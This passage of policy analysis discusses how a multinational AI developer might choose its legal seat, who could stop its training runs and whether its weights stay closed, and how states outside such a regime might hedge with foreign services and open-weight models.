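A joint developer would have to choose its legal seat carefully, because it would fail the home-state criterion under current law in India or Japan but pass the low bar in France or South Korea. The partners would also have to agree on who could stop a training run, and they would have to keep the weights closed, although many national projects want to share their models.

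A state that stayed out could combine foreign services, open-weight models and its own systems. Japan already does something like this, which Chatham House calls hedging. Hedging requires skilled buyers and can make both superpowers suspicious. A group of states could also threaten to switch to open models if Washington restricted access, as the Hindustan Times article suggests, but the threat is credible only while good open models keep appearing. If the regime led Z.ai and its Chinese competitors to close their weights and apply for licenses, the states that had stayed out would lose their main alternative.
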